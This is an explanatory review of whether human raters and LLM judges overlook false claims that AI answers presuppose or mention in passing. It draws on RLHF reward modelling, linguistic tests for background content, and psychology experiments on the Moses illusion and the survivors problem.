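# Do graders of AI answers miss falsehoods stated as background?

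## How AI answers are graded, and what counts as background in an answer

Developers of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use grades both to train their models and to test them. A grader reads a model's answer to a question and scores it, or picks the better of two answers. Some graders are people, called human raters, and others are LLM judges, which are language models prompted to score or compare answers. Training makes a model more likely to give answers that get high grades, so errors that graders regularly overlook are likely to persist.

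Graders might miss a false background claim, which is a false claim that an answer presupposes or mentions in passing rather than making it the main point. To explain why, this section describes what graders do and how linguists tell background from main point.

### From human raters to LLM judges

The classic way to train a model on human grades is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes in three steps. First, developers train a language model to answer users' questions. Next, they collect people's preferences among answers and use them to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict what raters will like. Finally, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores each one, and the developers adjust the language model towards the answers that score well.

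Reward models commonly use the Bradley-Terry formula for paired comparisons. The reward model assigns each answer a number r, and the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Equal values of r give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Training uses only the raters' choices, adjusting the reward model until the formula fits them. If an answer contains a false remark and the raters choose as though it were absent, the remark does not lower the answer's r. The grade also covers the whole answer (Lambert notes that RLHF works on complete responses, not on single words), so a false subordinate clause never gets a separate grade.

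LLM judges came into this process early. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) begins its account with the reward models of 2022, which developers trained on human-labelled pairs. It then describes work from 2023 that prompted GPT-4 to score or compare answers directly, and a simulation of RLHF that replaced human feedback with an LLM judge's verdicts. More recent methods often give the judge a rubric, a written list of criteria for the specific question.

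Some developers have since moved most of the grading to models. The Chinese company DeepSeek still uses fixed rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to check, according to its technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). For tasks that are hard to check, it has dropped the conventional reward model, which relies on a large amount of human annotation. The model being trained now grades those answers itself, using rubrics, and DeepSeek reports that this needs only a small, varied set of human annotations.

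The same LLM judge can score a model's answers in both training and testing. *Rubricon* (2026) describes training a model on 1,204 health questions and testing it on another 500. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored the answers in both stages, using rubrics written by human experts in the final test. Reusing a judge is a sensible way to save resources, but if the judge consistently missed some kind of error, that would affect both stages, and the test would be unlikely to reveal it.

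For factual questions, a grader often has a reference answer, which is an answer known to be correct. In the training set-up of *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026), an LLM judge receives the question, the reference answer and the model's response. The response earns a reward of 1 if the judge calls it correct and 0 otherwise. The paper warns that weaker judges may pass long but incorrect responses, which rewards the model for wrong answers. Reference answers are also of limited use for checking background claims, because they normally cover only what the question asked, and a response may contain much more.

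### One false claim in three forms

Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 and the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911. It is therefore false that she won two Nobel Prizes in physics. An AI answer could convey this falsehood in at least three ways:

- Asserted: "Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes in physics."
- In passing: "Marie Curie, who won two Nobel Prizes in physics, left notebooks that are still radioactive."
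- Presupposed: "Marie Curie's notebooks from before her second Nobel Prize in physics are still radioactive."

Suppose a user has asked whether any of Curie's belongings are still radioactive. The claim about the notebooks is then the main point of the second and third sentences. Linguists would call this claim at-issue content, which Syrett and Koev (2014) define in *Experimental Evidence for the Truth Conditional Contribution and Shifting Information Status* as content that expresses the main point and directly addresses the question under discussion. The claim about the prizes is background in both sentences, though its grammatical form differs.

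The second sentence carries it in a non-restrictive clause, a clause that adds a remark about someone whom the sentence has already identified. Commas usually set it off. (In "the chemist who lives next door", by contrast, the clause has no commas and is needed to pick out the right chemist.)

The third sentence carries the claim as a presupposition, something a speaker takes for granted in using the sentence. A word or construction that creates a presupposition is called a presupposition trigger. The main trigger here is the possessive phrase "her second Nobel Prize in physics", which makes sense only if there was such a prize, but "before" also implies that the award took place. Triggers are very common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) lists "the", "stop", "know" and "after" among many others. For example, anyone who says that China has stopped stockpiling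 metals presupposes that it used to stockpile them.

Listeners often accept a presupposition they had not heard before and add it to what both parties take for granted, without interrupting the conversation. Linguists call this accommodation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it tends to work only when the new information is neither contentious nor otherwise remarkable. A second physics prize for Curie seems to meet that condition, since she was a physicist, won a physics prize, and won two Nobel Prizes.

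### Two tests for background

The negation test works because background content usually survives when a speaker denies a sentence or turns it into a question. "Marie Curie did not win two Nobel Prizes in physics" removes the false claim and is true. "Marie Curie's notebooks from before her second Nobel Prize in physics are not radioactive" keeps the claim of a second physics prize, and so does "Are Marie Curie's notebooks from before her second Nobel Prize in physics still radioactive?" Content in a non-restrictive clause also passes the test, since "Marie Curie, who won two Nobel Prizes in physics, did not leave radioactive notebooks" still commits the speaker to both prizes.

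Negation therefore separates background from the main point, but not a presupposition from a remark in passing. Onea and Benz give a way to do that in *Projective content*. A presupposition sounds natural just after someone has established the same fact, because the speaker is treating it as old information. A non-restrictive clause that repeats the fact sounds odd, because speakers normally use such clauses to offer new information. If one person has just said that Curie won two physics prizes, another can speak of "her second Nobel Prize in physics", but would hardly add "who won two Nobel Prizes in physics".

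The negation test has exceptions. A speaker can cancel a presupposition by denying it, as in "The notebooks can't date from before her second Nobel Prize in physics, because there was no such prize." Some inferences also survive negation but not an "if" clause, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy advises trying several constructions.

The other test relies on how people object. Yablo, in *Non-Catastrophic Presupposition Failure*, illustrates it with the sentence "I'm picking my guru up at the airport." A listener can reply, "Hey, wait a minute, I didn't know you had a guru." It would be silly to reply that way about the airport trip, since the sentence was meant to tell the listener about it. In the Curie case, the reply would be "Hey, wait a minute, her second prize was in chemistry." A plain "No, that's not true" would sound like a denial that the notebooks are radioactive. Kim and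 Misra (2025), in *Hey, wait a minute*, treat the phrase as a signal of digression and hold that a reply to background content feels unnatural without such a signal.

Syrett and Koev tested both kinds of objection on students, using sentences with appositives, which include non-restrictive clauses and shorter insertions such as "a classical violinist". In the first experiment, 42 students chose the better way to reject a given part of a sentence. They chose "Hey, wait a minute" over "That's not true" 77% of the time for appositives, but also 54% of the time for main clauses, perhaps because it is a polite way to disagree. The phrase alone is therefore weak evidence that something is background.

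A second experiment asked 38 students which part of a sentence a direct "No" rejected. They picked the main clause 74% of the time, but when a non-restrictive clause came at the end of the sentence, they took "No" to reject that clause in roughly a third of cases. Onea and Benz report an argument by the linguist Snider that such results may have other explanations. Whether a clause counts as background seems to be a matter of degree, and a false clause is probably better hidden in the middle of a sentence than at the end.

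Whether a claim is background also depends on the user's question. The false sentence "Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes in physics" is grammatically a full assertion. It is the main point if the user asked about her prizes, but a side remark in a long answer about her radioactive notebooks. A study of background claims in AI answers can vary a claim's grammar, its relation to the question, or both, and results for one may not apply to the other.

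### Three reasons for a missed error

In theory, readers should check background claims less. Lombardi Vallauri (2021), in *Manipulative Shallow Processing Induced by Presuppositions and Topics*, argues that a speaker who asserts something openly tries to change listeners' beliefs, and that listeners respond with epistemic vigilance, checking what they are told before they believe it. A presupposition conceals the attempt, so it should meet less vigilance and more shallow processing, in which readers stop before working out and checking the full meaning of every word. The evidence that Lombardi Vallauri reviews is mixed. Behavioural experiments suggest that people pay less attention to presuppositions, but some measurements of brain activity show that presuppositions take more effort to process than assertions. Lombardi Vallauri offers a possible but unconfirmed explanation, that the effort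 of accommodating new information leaves less for judging it.

A grader can give the notebook answer full marks for three different reasons, so even a clear record of missed errors would not settle the question.

The grader may not know that Curie's second prize was in chemistry. In that case, the phrasing has little to do with the missed error, and the same grader would probably also accept the falsehood if it were stated directly. A reference source might help, but more careful reading would help only if it prompted the grader to look the fact up.

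The grader may also know about the chemistry prize but fail to use that knowledge while reading. Psychologists call this a semantic illusion, and it is the case of most interest here. In their standard example, people are asked how many animals Moses took on the ark, and they answer even though they know it was Noah.

Finally, the grader may notice the error and let it pass as minor. This is sometimes reasonable. Yablo cites an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, in which people debate the merits of two politicians they mistakenly believe are the presidential candidates. The mistake ruins the discussion if the purpose is to decide how to vote, but makes little difference if it is to compare the two characters. Similarly, Curie's notebooks are radioactive regardless of what she won, so a grader instructed only to check whether the answer addresses the question could defend a full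 score. That score would still teach the model that the error carries no penalty.

A grader who misses a falsehood may not have known the fact or may not have checked it, and the high score is the same either way. Researchers can separate the two cases with a knowledge check, a later test of whether the grader knew the fact. For instance, they could ask, "In which field did Marie Curie win her second Nobel Prize?" and set aside the misses of graders who answer "physics". Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025) give a good example of such a check in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, although they tested language models answering questions, not graders. They asked each model directly about German political parties' positions on 38 policy claims. They asked three times whether a party held a position and three times whether it held the opposite one, so a model that always said yes would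 get half the answers wrong. They used these answers to interpret the models' replies to questions that took a false position for granted.

Any knowledge check is hard to time. Asking before the grading alerts the grader to the error, and asking afterwards risks testing someone who has just read the wrong answer. Researchers also cannot use the check to determine whether a grader overlooked the error or forgave it. To find out, they have to ask graders to mark or list the errors they saw, separately from the score.

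### Whose falsehood it is

Lachenmaier and colleagues tested whether models correct false premises in a user's question. A user might ask, "Where did Marie Curie work when she won her second Nobel Prize in physics?" Some models accept the premise and answer. Correcting it means contradicting the user, and Lachenmaier and colleagues link this to the human habit of sparing other people embarrassment.

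An answer can contain a false background claim even when the user's question is faultless. In that case the model has added the error, and the grader, whether a person or a model, should catch it. The grader doesn't have to worry about embarrassing a questioner. False premises in questions and false background in answers can overlap, because a model that accepts a false premise often repeats it, and the grader then sees the falsehood in both places. Still, evidence that models accept users' false premises does not by itself show that graders miss false background claims in answers.

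The question is whether graders who would reject "Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes in physics" as a statement on its own miss the same claim more often when it sits in a "who" clause or behind the words "her second". A direct test would give graders AI answers containing all three forms, then check whether they knew the facts, and compare the detection rate (the share of false claims that graders report) for each form. It would also include answers that state the prizes correctly, to count false alarms (true claims that graders report as false), because a grader who objected to everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Few studies have run anything close to this test on AI answers, and most of the relevant evidence comes from experiments with other readers or other kinds of error.

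## The Moses illusion: missing an error one knows to be an error

The standard example of a semantic illusion is the question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?", which wrongly presupposes that Moses, rather than Noah, took them. Psychologists have studied this question and similar ones since 1981. Their participants answered trivia questions rather than graded AI answers, so the results apply to graders only indirectly. Still, the results help explain how a knowledgeable reader can miss a false claim, and which remedies are unlikely to help much.

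### The original experiments

Erickson and Mattson first demonstrated the effect in *From Words to Meaning* (1981). They told participants that some questions might be faulty and have no answer, then asked them trivia questions, four of which contained a wrong word. Song and Schwarz modelled a warning on theirs in *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions* (2008). They gave the example "Why was President Gerald Ford forced to resign his office?", explained that nobody had forced Ford to resign, and told participants to write "can't say" for such questions.

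Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020) report in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* that Erickson and Mattson's participants, despite being warned, answered the faulty questions as if they were sound 52.3% of the time. Researchers call this percentage the illusion rate. The participants had the relevant knowledge, so ignorance does not explain their errors.

Erickson and Mattson then turned the questions into statements, such as "Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark", and asked participants whether each was true or false. The illusion rate fell to 26.5%. They also tried other names in place of Moses. Participants missed more errors when the name was closer in meaning to Noah, and the illusion disappeared when the name was Nixon. Any explanation of the illusion therefore has to account for this effect of similarity.

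### Four explanations

Reder and Kusbit tested four possible explanations for the illusion in *Locus of the Moses Illusion* (1991). Kamas, Reder and Ayers review the results in *Partial matching in the Moses illusion* (1996).

Reder and Kusbit tested whether people notice the wrong name but politely answer the question the speaker must have meant. Under "literal" instructions, participants had to reply "can't say" to faulty questions. Under "gist" instructions, they had to ignore small errors and answer "two". If people normally notice the error and then choose to overlook it, the literal task should be easier, because they only have to notice it. Participants found the gist task easier. In the first experiment they were right about 76% of the time under gist instructions and between 42% and 62% under literal ones, according to a table of earlier research in Büttner (2002), *Moses and the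 Ark*. They were also faster under gist instructions.

Speckmann and Unkelbach were not fully convinced, since this comparison works only if participants remember and follow their instructions. They instead used multiple-choice questions that always included "can't say" as an option, so that rejecting a question would not seem uncooperative. The 98 students in their first experiment still gave the illusory answer to 49% of the faulty questions. Politeness probably explains little of the illusion in the laboratory, where participants are told to report errors. It could matter more for graders who are given no instructions about errors mentioned in passing.

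Another possibility is that readers skip over the name. Reder and Kusbit had participants advance through questions one word at a time and recorded how long they spent on each word. If skipping were the cause, participants should have spent less time on "Moses" when they missed the error. If anything, they spent more.

People might also have the right fact in memory but fail to retrieve it. In several experiments, Reder and Kusbit had participants study the relevant facts, such as that Noah took two animals of each kind on the Ark, before the questions began. Studying made participants faster and improved their knowledge of the answers, but it did not reliably help them spot wrong names. Büttner's table gives an illusion rate of 31% for studied facts and 35% for other facts, over two experiments. This suggests that briefing graders on the subject first may not help them much to catch errors.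 A reference answer may work better, because a grader can compare it directly with the AI answer, whereas Reder and Kusbit's participants had to rely on memory.

The remaining explanation is partial matching, in which readers do compare the question with what they remember but accept it once enough of it fits. Kamas and colleagues describe memory as a network of linked concepts. Moses has many links to the story of the Ark, since he and Noah are both old, bearded men from the Bible who feature in stories about water. Those links are enough for readers to accept his name, whereas Nixon has no such links. Kamas and colleagues add that loose matching is usually an advantage, because people rarely meet a fact in exactly the words in which they learned it.

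Experiments on similarity directly support the fourth explanation, which ruling out the other three does not prove. Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025), in *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, compared strong impostors such as Moses with weaker ones such as Goliath, a biblical figure who has less in common with Noah. With no time limit, participants caught 30% of the strong impostors and 47% of the weak ones. A wrong name can also be harder to notice when it sounds like the right one. Shafto and MacKay (2000), in *The Moses, Mega-Moses, and Armstrong Illusions*, asked about the famous line that Louis Armstrong spoke when he first set foot on the moon. People usually accept the question, although they know that Louis Armstrong was a jazz musician.

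### More perceptive, or only more suspicious?

People may report more errors only because they have become more willing to object. Kamas and colleagues therefore counted false alarms (questions without errors that participants rejected) as well as detected errors. They used both rates to calculate a sensitivity score, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

The second experiment by Kamas and colleagues comes closest to grading. One group of students answered the questions and said "can't say" to faulty ones. Another group only pressed a button to label each question "distorted" or "normal". Kamas and colleagues expected the second group to do much better, because it could look for errors without also having to find answers. They analysed a student's response to a question only if the student later passed a knowledge check on it.

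The students who only looked for errors caught 62% of them, against 40% for those who also answered the questions. But they also raised more false alarms (11% against 5%), and their sensitivity was only slightly higher (0.83 against 0.79, not a statistically significant difference). The students who also answered had replied "don't know" to many faulty questions, an option the others lacked. The share of faulty questions treated as sound was almost identical, at 38% for those who only looked for errors and 37% for those who also answered. With about 26 students in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest improvement. Still, students who knew the facts and only had to look for errors missed more than a third of them.

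Drawing attention to the wrong word helped a little. In two experiments, Kamas and colleagues printed the key name in capital letters, as in "How many animals of each kind did MOSES take on the Ark?" On average, participants treated 25% of these faulty questions as sound, compared with 34% when the name was in ordinary type. They became slightly better at telling faulty questions from sound ones, but they also wrongly rejected more sound ones, because they became warier of any question with a capitalised word.

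Only one change made participants more perceptive without making them significantly more suspicious. Before the Moses question, Kamas and colleagues asked some participants "What sea did Moses part?", which brings to mind something that distinguishes Moses from Noah. They asked others "What religions study the story of Moses?", which applies equally to both men, or an unrelated question. Participants detected the error 59% of the time after the distinguishing question, 48% after the shared one and 47% after the unrelated one. Kamas and colleagues conclude that matching depends on the features of a concept. Capital letters make all of a name's features more prominent, including those Moses shares with Noah, while the question about the sea highlights a difference. This method is hard to apply to grading because whoever writes the hint must already know which word is wrong.

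Asking for accuracy may also help. Büttner's table includes a 1997 Dutch experiment by van Jaarsveld, Dijkstra and Hermans, in which participants judged whether questions were accurately phrased. The illusion rate was 18.3% when the instructions stressed accuracy and 32.9% when they gave speed and accuracy equal weight. That is a large difference for a small change in instructions, but we can't tell from the illusion rate alone whether people got better at spotting errors or just became readier to call any question wrong.

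Kamas and colleagues also report that reading a faulty question can make people fail a later knowledge check. In a related experiment from their laboratory, participants who had read the question with "Moses" were more likely to name Moses when later asked who took the animals on the Ark. Across all the questions, participants answered with the wrong term 13.8% of the time after a faulty question, 2.7% after a sound one, and 3.3% after one that mentioned neither term. This probably has little effect on the illusion rate, which only fell from 54% to 52% when Speckmann and Unkelbach excluded every question on which a participant failed the later check. But the errors on the later check suggest that a grader who misses a falsehood may believe it afterwards, at least for a few minutes.

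### Harder print and higher pay

If readers accept the Moses question because it feels familiar, making it harder to read might make them more careful. Song and Schwarz tested this with 32 students, some of whom read the questions in black Arial and others in a grey, script-like font. Of the 17 students who read the Moses question in Arial, 15 (88%) answered "two", compared with 8 of the 15 (53%) who read it in the script-like font.

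The difficult font also made students doubt a correct answer. Song and Schwarz asked them which country is famous for cuckoo clocks, chocolate, banks and pocket knives. With the difficult font, the share who answered "Switzerland" fell from 88% to 53%, as more students named another country or said they did not know. A second experiment, with 60 students, replaced the Moses question with one about what swallowed Joshua in the Bible (Jonah was the one swallowed, and the usual answer is a whale or a fish). The difficult font reduced the illusion rate from 47% to 23%. Correct answers to the Switzerland question fell from 63% to 50%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

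Song and Schwarz infer that hard-to-read print makes people less willing to trust the first answer that comes to mind, whether it is right or wrong. The samples were small and each experiment used only one faulty question, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. If the explanation is right, it is slightly worrying for the grading of AI answers, which are usually fluent and easy to read. Using a hard-to-read font would not necessarily improve grading, because it also made correct judgements less common.

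Kaiser presented three studies in 2025 on whether a typo or a missing word elsewhere in the sentence changes how well people detect the wrong name. Any effect probably matters less for AI answers, which seldom contain such slips, than for hastily written text.

Perhaps participants miss the error because they do not care enough. Speckmann and Unkelbach tested this in the last two of their four experiments, which had 914 participants altogether. They divided 613 students into three groups. One group received a flat €4. The other two could also win or lose money on each of 40 questions, either 15 or 30 cents depending on the group, for a bonus of up to €12.

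Out of 20 faulty questions, students gave an average of 8.9 illusory answers without the incentive and 7.8 with the larger one. The trend was statistically significant in the first of the two experiments and in the combined data, but not in the second experiment alone. The number of correct answers did not rise significantly. Students with money at stake chose "don't know" more often, which cost them nothing. They seem to have become more cautious but no better at seeing what was wrong. These results give little reason to expect that paying graders more for accuracy would prevent this kind of oversight.

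### Do people who miss the error sense it?

The illusion looks like a good example of what psychologists call fast and slow thinking. According to this account, a quick, effortless process supplies the answer "two", and a slower, more demanding one can correct it. People who fall for the illusion have not made the effort, so they should have no idea that anything is wrong. Some psychologists use questions like the Moses one to measure how inclined a person is to stop and think.

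Beucler and colleagues tested this account by asking 100 participants 20 questions, half of them faulty, and having them answer each question twice. For the first answer, participants had five seconds and had to keep a pattern of crosses in memory, to limit the attention they could give the question. They then saw the question again and could take as long as they wanted. After each answer, they rated their confidence from 0% to 100%.

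Slow thinking clearly helps people catch the error, but it isn't always necessary, since some see the error straight away. Participants rejected 20% of the faulty questions at once, and 36% after they had time to think. Of the errors that a participant eventually caught, an average of 46% were caught on the first attempt. This figure fell to 28% in a second experiment, which had a four-second limit and a more difficult pattern.

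The confidence ratings also conflict with the simple account. In the first experiment, participants averaged 72% confidence when they gave a wrong quick answer to a faulty question and 90% when they correctly answered a sound one. The gap was similar in the second experiment, at 71% against 87%. Beucler and colleagues conclude that people who answer "two" often have some sense that something is off. They propose that two intuitions compete from the start, one for "two" and one for "Noah", and that the stronger one determines the quick answer. On their account, people feel doubt when the two are close in strength.

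There are reasons to be careful with this conclusion. A confidence of 72% is still high, and Beucler and colleagues say that the drop need not mean that people consciously detect the error. They also chose questions that most people in an earlier study could answer, but did not check what each of their own participants knew. People who know less about a topic are probably both less confident and more likely to miss an error, which could explain part of the gap. The theory also predicts that people who miss a weak impostor such as Goliath should have more doubts than people who miss Moses, but in the third experiment, with 200 participants, their confidence was almost the same (73% and 74%).

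Participants who went on to correct themselves had initially been much less confident than those who stuck to the wrong answer. The latter were only slightly less confident than people who had correctly answered sound questions, and in the first experiment that difference was no longer significant when Beucler and colleagues left out "don't know" replies. Asking graders how sure they are might therefore identify answers that deserve a second look. It would probably help less with errors that graders miss twice, and participants got most of the faulty questions (63%) wrong both times.

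### From answering questions to grading answers

A person answering the Moses question has to come up with "two", while a grader only has to judge an answer already given, which may make errors easier to catch. Erickson and Mattson's illusion rate was about half as high for statements as for questions, and Büttner, comparing the two formats directly, also found more illusions with questions. But turning the question into a statement can also move the false claim out of the background. "Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark" asserts what the question presupposed, and other experiments suggest that people catch more errors when the grammar of a sentence puts the wrong word in focus. The lower rate for statements may therefore be due as much to this shift as to the difference between answering and judging.

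Graders can reread an answer and look up a doubtful claim, which gives them some advantage over the participants in these experiments. But rereading gave Beucler and colleagues' participants only limited help, and people rarely look up a claim that seems right to them.

In other respects a grader's task is harder. Participants in most of these experiments knew that some questions were faulty, and often half the questions were. They read one sentence at a time, each with at most one wrong word. A grader may have to read several paragraphs of mostly true claims, and may be asked to judge helpfulness and style as well as accuracy. Graders are probably less alert to a wrong name than people just warned about trick questions, though none of these experiments tested this.

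The illusion also depends on the type of error. Researchers choose impostors that resemble the correct word, so the illusion rates apply to errors of that kind. Some false claims in AI answers are more like Nixon on the Ark, and graders who know the subject should catch them easily. Others are near misses, such as a reference to Curie's second physics prize, and partial matching predicts that human raters will often overlook these even when they know the correct fact. Partial matching is a theory of human memory, so it makes no direct prediction about LLM judges, although researchers have also tried Moses questions on ChatGPT.

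## The survivors problem: how a fitting context hides a wrong word

The Moses question depends on a fact that some people never learned, so researchers have to check whether participants knew it before they can interpret a miss. In 1993 Barton and Sanford tried a question that requires only ordinary vocabulary. Their participants read about a tourist flight from Vienna to Barcelona that crashed on the border between France and Spain, leaving wreckage in both countries. The authorities were trying to decide where to bury the survivors, and participants had to suggest a place.

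Many participants suggested a burial place for the survivors, though everyone knows that survivors are alive. Barton and Sanford counted participants as having noticed the error if they mentioned it in their answer or said in a detailed interview afterwards that they had seen it. In *Depth of Processing and Semantic Anomalies*, a doctoral thesis that reviews and extends this work, Bohan (2007) reports that people who had missed the error were surprised when they learned of it.

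### Four experiments on one error

Barton and Sanford varied the words for the victims, the kind of accident and the information around the question. The detection rates below come from Büttner's table of earlier research.

| Experiment | Version | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "survivors" | 60% |
| 1 | "injured", "wounded" or "maimed" | 17.5% |
| 1 | "surviving injured" and similar phrases | 66% |
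| 2 | "surviving dead" | 23% |
| 3 | survivors of a plane crash (four wordings) | 26% to 46% |
| 3 | survivors of a bicycle crash (four wordings) | 73% to 93% |
| 4 | survivors introduced in a separate sentence | 76% |
| 4 | the same, with information relevant to the place of burial | 49% |
| 4 | the same, with attention drawn to the error | 100% |

The first experiment bears most directly on background claims. Barton and Sanford asked people to define the four words, and only the definitions of "survivors" mentioned being alive. People who read about burying the "injured" still took the writer to mean living people, but this was presupposed rather than part of the word's core meaning, and they caught the error far less often than people who read "survivors". However, "the injured" can loosely include people who were hurt and later died, so burying them is a milder mistake than burying survivors.

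"Surviving dead" is a plain contradiction, and over three-quarters of readers missed it. Barton and Sanford attribute this to "dead" suiting a burial so well that readers do not examine the rest of the phrase. Bohan compares the 23% who noticed with 66% for "survivors" alone, whereas Büttner gives the 66% figure for "surviving injured", but the drop is large in either case.

In the fourth experiment, participants read "Suppose there was an aircrash with many survivors. Where should they be buried?" They were less likely to notice that survivors aren't buried when extra information helped them decide on a burial place, but irrelevant information did not have this effect. People seem to have become absorbed in solving the problem and paid less attention to whether it made sense.

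### Fit with the scene or resemblance to the right word

Barton and Sanford explain their results by global fit. On this account, a reader quickly matches a passage to a familiar kind of scene, such as an air disaster, and uses that scene to interpret each new word. The first check is fast and crude, and tests only whether the word belongs with the scene. A word that fails gets more attention, but one that passes may get little further analysis unless the writer has emphasised it or its core meaning makes the error obvious.

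Kamas and colleagues favour a different explanation for the Moses illusion, partial matching, which depends on how closely the wrong word resembles the right one rather than how well it fits the context. The two explanations often predict the same misses, because a word that resembles the right one usually fits the context too. To tell them apart, researchers have to vary either the resemblance or the fit while holding the other constant.

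The bicycle experiment comes close to doing this. "Survivors" resembles "dead" or "victims" just as much after a bicycle crash as after a plane crash, yet by Bohan's figures detection rose from 33% to 80% when the accident involved two cyclists. This favours global fit as the explanation. However, few bicycle crashes kill anyone, so the mention of a burial may itself have made readers suspicious.

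Van Oostendorp and Kok ran a second test in 1990, which Bohan also describes. Before judging statements about the Ark, some of their Dutch participants learned to associate a wrong name, such as "Adam", with words from the story, such as "Ark". This training raised the illusion rate from 17% to 32% for names that had little in common with the right one, and from 30% to 44% for names that had more. The training tied Adam to the scene without making him any more like Noah, though it may also simply have made the false statement feel familiar.

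In a single experiment in 2001, Hannon and Daneman varied both relationships, with questions such as which passenger liner an iceberg sank in the Pacific. Büttner's table gives detection rates of 53% for close impostors in a strong context and 56% in a weak one, compared with 64% and 68% for more distant impostors. Resemblance to the right word made a difference of 11 or 12 percentage points, and the strength of the context only 3 or 4. People who were good at retrieving knowledge from memory did better with close impostors, while people with a larger working memory (the capacity to hold and use information briefly) did better with strong contexts. If different abilities protect against the two kinds of miss, each account probably explains part of the problem.

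### Readers who miss the error

If a fitting word gets only a crude check, people who miss the error should read the wrong word much as they would read a correct one. Bohan tested this by tracking the eye movements of 22 students as they read 26 test stories. In one story, about a hijacking, "negotiation by the authorities with the hostages was brief". Authorities negotiate with hijackers, so "hostages" is wrong. In the control version, the authorities had "communication" with the hostages, so the word is acceptable. Each student read half of the stories with an error and half without, and described aloud any errors they noticed.

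The students reported 46% of the errors. When they reported an error, they had spent an average of 730 milliseconds in total on the critical word, compared with 450 when they missed the error and 484 when there was none. Their first glance at the word was about as long in all three cases. The extra time came from returning to the word after they had moved on, which suggests that people notice such errors with a slight delay. Daneman, Lennertz and Hannon found the same delay in *Shallow semantic processing of text*, using contradictory phrases such as "tranquillizing stimulants". Less skilled readers had particular trouble reporting these phrases.

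Bohan's students showed no sign of disturbance at the words they missed, but the experiment was small and had no knowledge check. Bohan ran three more eye-tracking studies with such a check, and published one with Sanford in 2008 as *Semantic Anomalies at the Borderline of Consciousness*. Across the thesis, Bohan reports some evidence that readers unconsciously process errors they fail to report, but calls the effects weak and in need of replication.

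Brain recordings also point towards shallow processing. Researchers use scalp electrodes to measure the electrical response to a word, called an event-related potential (ERP). An obviously wrong word, as in "He spread his warm bread with socks", produces a larger negative wave that peaks about 400 milliseconds after the word appears. This wave, the N400, is thought to reflect how easily a word's meaning fits its context. *Anomalies at the Borderline of Awareness* (Sanford, Leuthold and colleagues, 2011) compared obvious errors with errors that suit their context, such as burying survivors. Only the obvious errors produced an N400 effect. When participants missed an error, the recordings gave no evidence that they had detected it unconsciously.

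A later study casts doubt on that last result. Cook, Walsh and colleagues (2016), in *Validation of semantic illusions independent of anomaly detection*, tracked people's eyes while they judged statements true or false. Errors caused immediate difficulty only if they were loosely related to the correct information and participants detected them. But all the errors caused difficulty slightly later, including the undetected ones. Cook and colleagues relate this to a model in which readers first connect a word to its context by rough fit and then check it against memory, a step that can continue after their eyes have moved on.

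The difference in task may explain part of the conflict. Cook and colleagues' participants had to judge whether each statement was true, which gave them a reason to consult their memory, while Bohan's students were mostly reading to understand a story. Cook and colleagues' findings are consistent with an older truth-judging experiment, described by Bohan, in which van Oostendorp and de Mul found in 1990 that people took longer to accept a false statement as true than to reject one.

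Grading is closer to judging truth than to reading a story, so graders who miss an error may well have partly processed it. That would not make the grade more accurate, because a developer who trains a model on the scores doesn't see a grader's hesitation.

### Harder sentences and different instructions

Bohan also tested whether errors are easier to miss in complicated sentences. Sixty students answered questions about short news stories, including a question about officials who must "negotiate the demands of the hostages". In one version of each question, extra information came before the wrong word, so readers had more to hold in mind when they reached it. In the other version, the information came after the wrong word.

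While answering, students noticed only 10% of the errors in each version. Bohan then had them reread the stories and look for errors. They found another 30% in the easier version and 21% in the harder one, for totals of 40% and 31%. The extra load therefore mattered only when students were looking for errors. These rates depend on students' reports of when they had noticed each error. They made those reports after Bohan had explained the error to them, and some may have given themselves too much credit.

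*Degrees of processing and memory load*, a conference abstract by Bohan, Sanford and Newlands, reports a far larger gap on similar material. Participants recognised 97% of errors under low load and 52% under high load. The effect runs in the same direction in both experiments, but its size is still very uncertain.

The low rate on first reading is striking because the students had some warning. Bohan had shown them a sample error (a story about a cloned cow called Dolly, who was in fact a sheep) and asked them to circle any others, but their main task was to give their opinions on the news. When they reread the stories to look for errors, the total caught rose from 10% to 35.5%. The second reading also gave them another chance to notice errors, so the new instructions do not explain all of the increase. In the eye-tracking experiment, which gave separate groups different instructions, students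 told to search for errors caught 52% and those told to concentrate on comprehension caught 40%. With 10 and 12 students in the groups, this difference was not statistically reliable.

In a further experiment that Bohan supervised, bold type modestly helped participants notice errors. By the end of the second reading, they had noticed 69% of errors when the wrong word was in bold and 60% when it was in ordinary type. Bolding an earlier word that made the later one wrong worked equally well, such as "ransacked" in a story where armed police, not robbers, ransack a bank. Bolding an unrelated word had almost no effect. Part of the gain may have come from participants being more suspicious of any highlighted word, as with the capital letters that Kamas and colleagues tried.

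### How precisely readers register a word

Another method, the text-change experiment, measures how much of a word's meaning readers retain and doesn't require them to judge whether anything is false. Participants read a passage twice and say whether any word changed the second time. The change in meaning can be small, as when "finished" becomes "completed", or large, as when it becomes "started". If readers have stored only the rough meaning of a word, they should notice large changes more often than small ones.

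Sanford found that people noticed small changes to a word more often when it was in a prominent position, such as a main clause. In 2002, Sanford and Sturt used such results to argue that readers process some words in a sentence more deeply than others, and often don't need to analyze the sentence fully.

The preceding sentence can have a similar effect. In *Depth of processing, underspecification, and text change-blindness*, Sanford, Sturt and colleagues used a sentence about a man with a hat who had been arrested. One group first read that everyone was wondering which man had been arrested, which makes the hat important for identifying him. Another read only that everyone was wondering what was going on. On the second reading, "hat" became "cap" or "dog". Readers noticed changes more often when the opening sentence had focused on the man. In the published version of this work, that advantage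 was greater for small changes than for large ones. People who had no reason to care about the hat may have stored little more than "something on his head", which a cap also matches.

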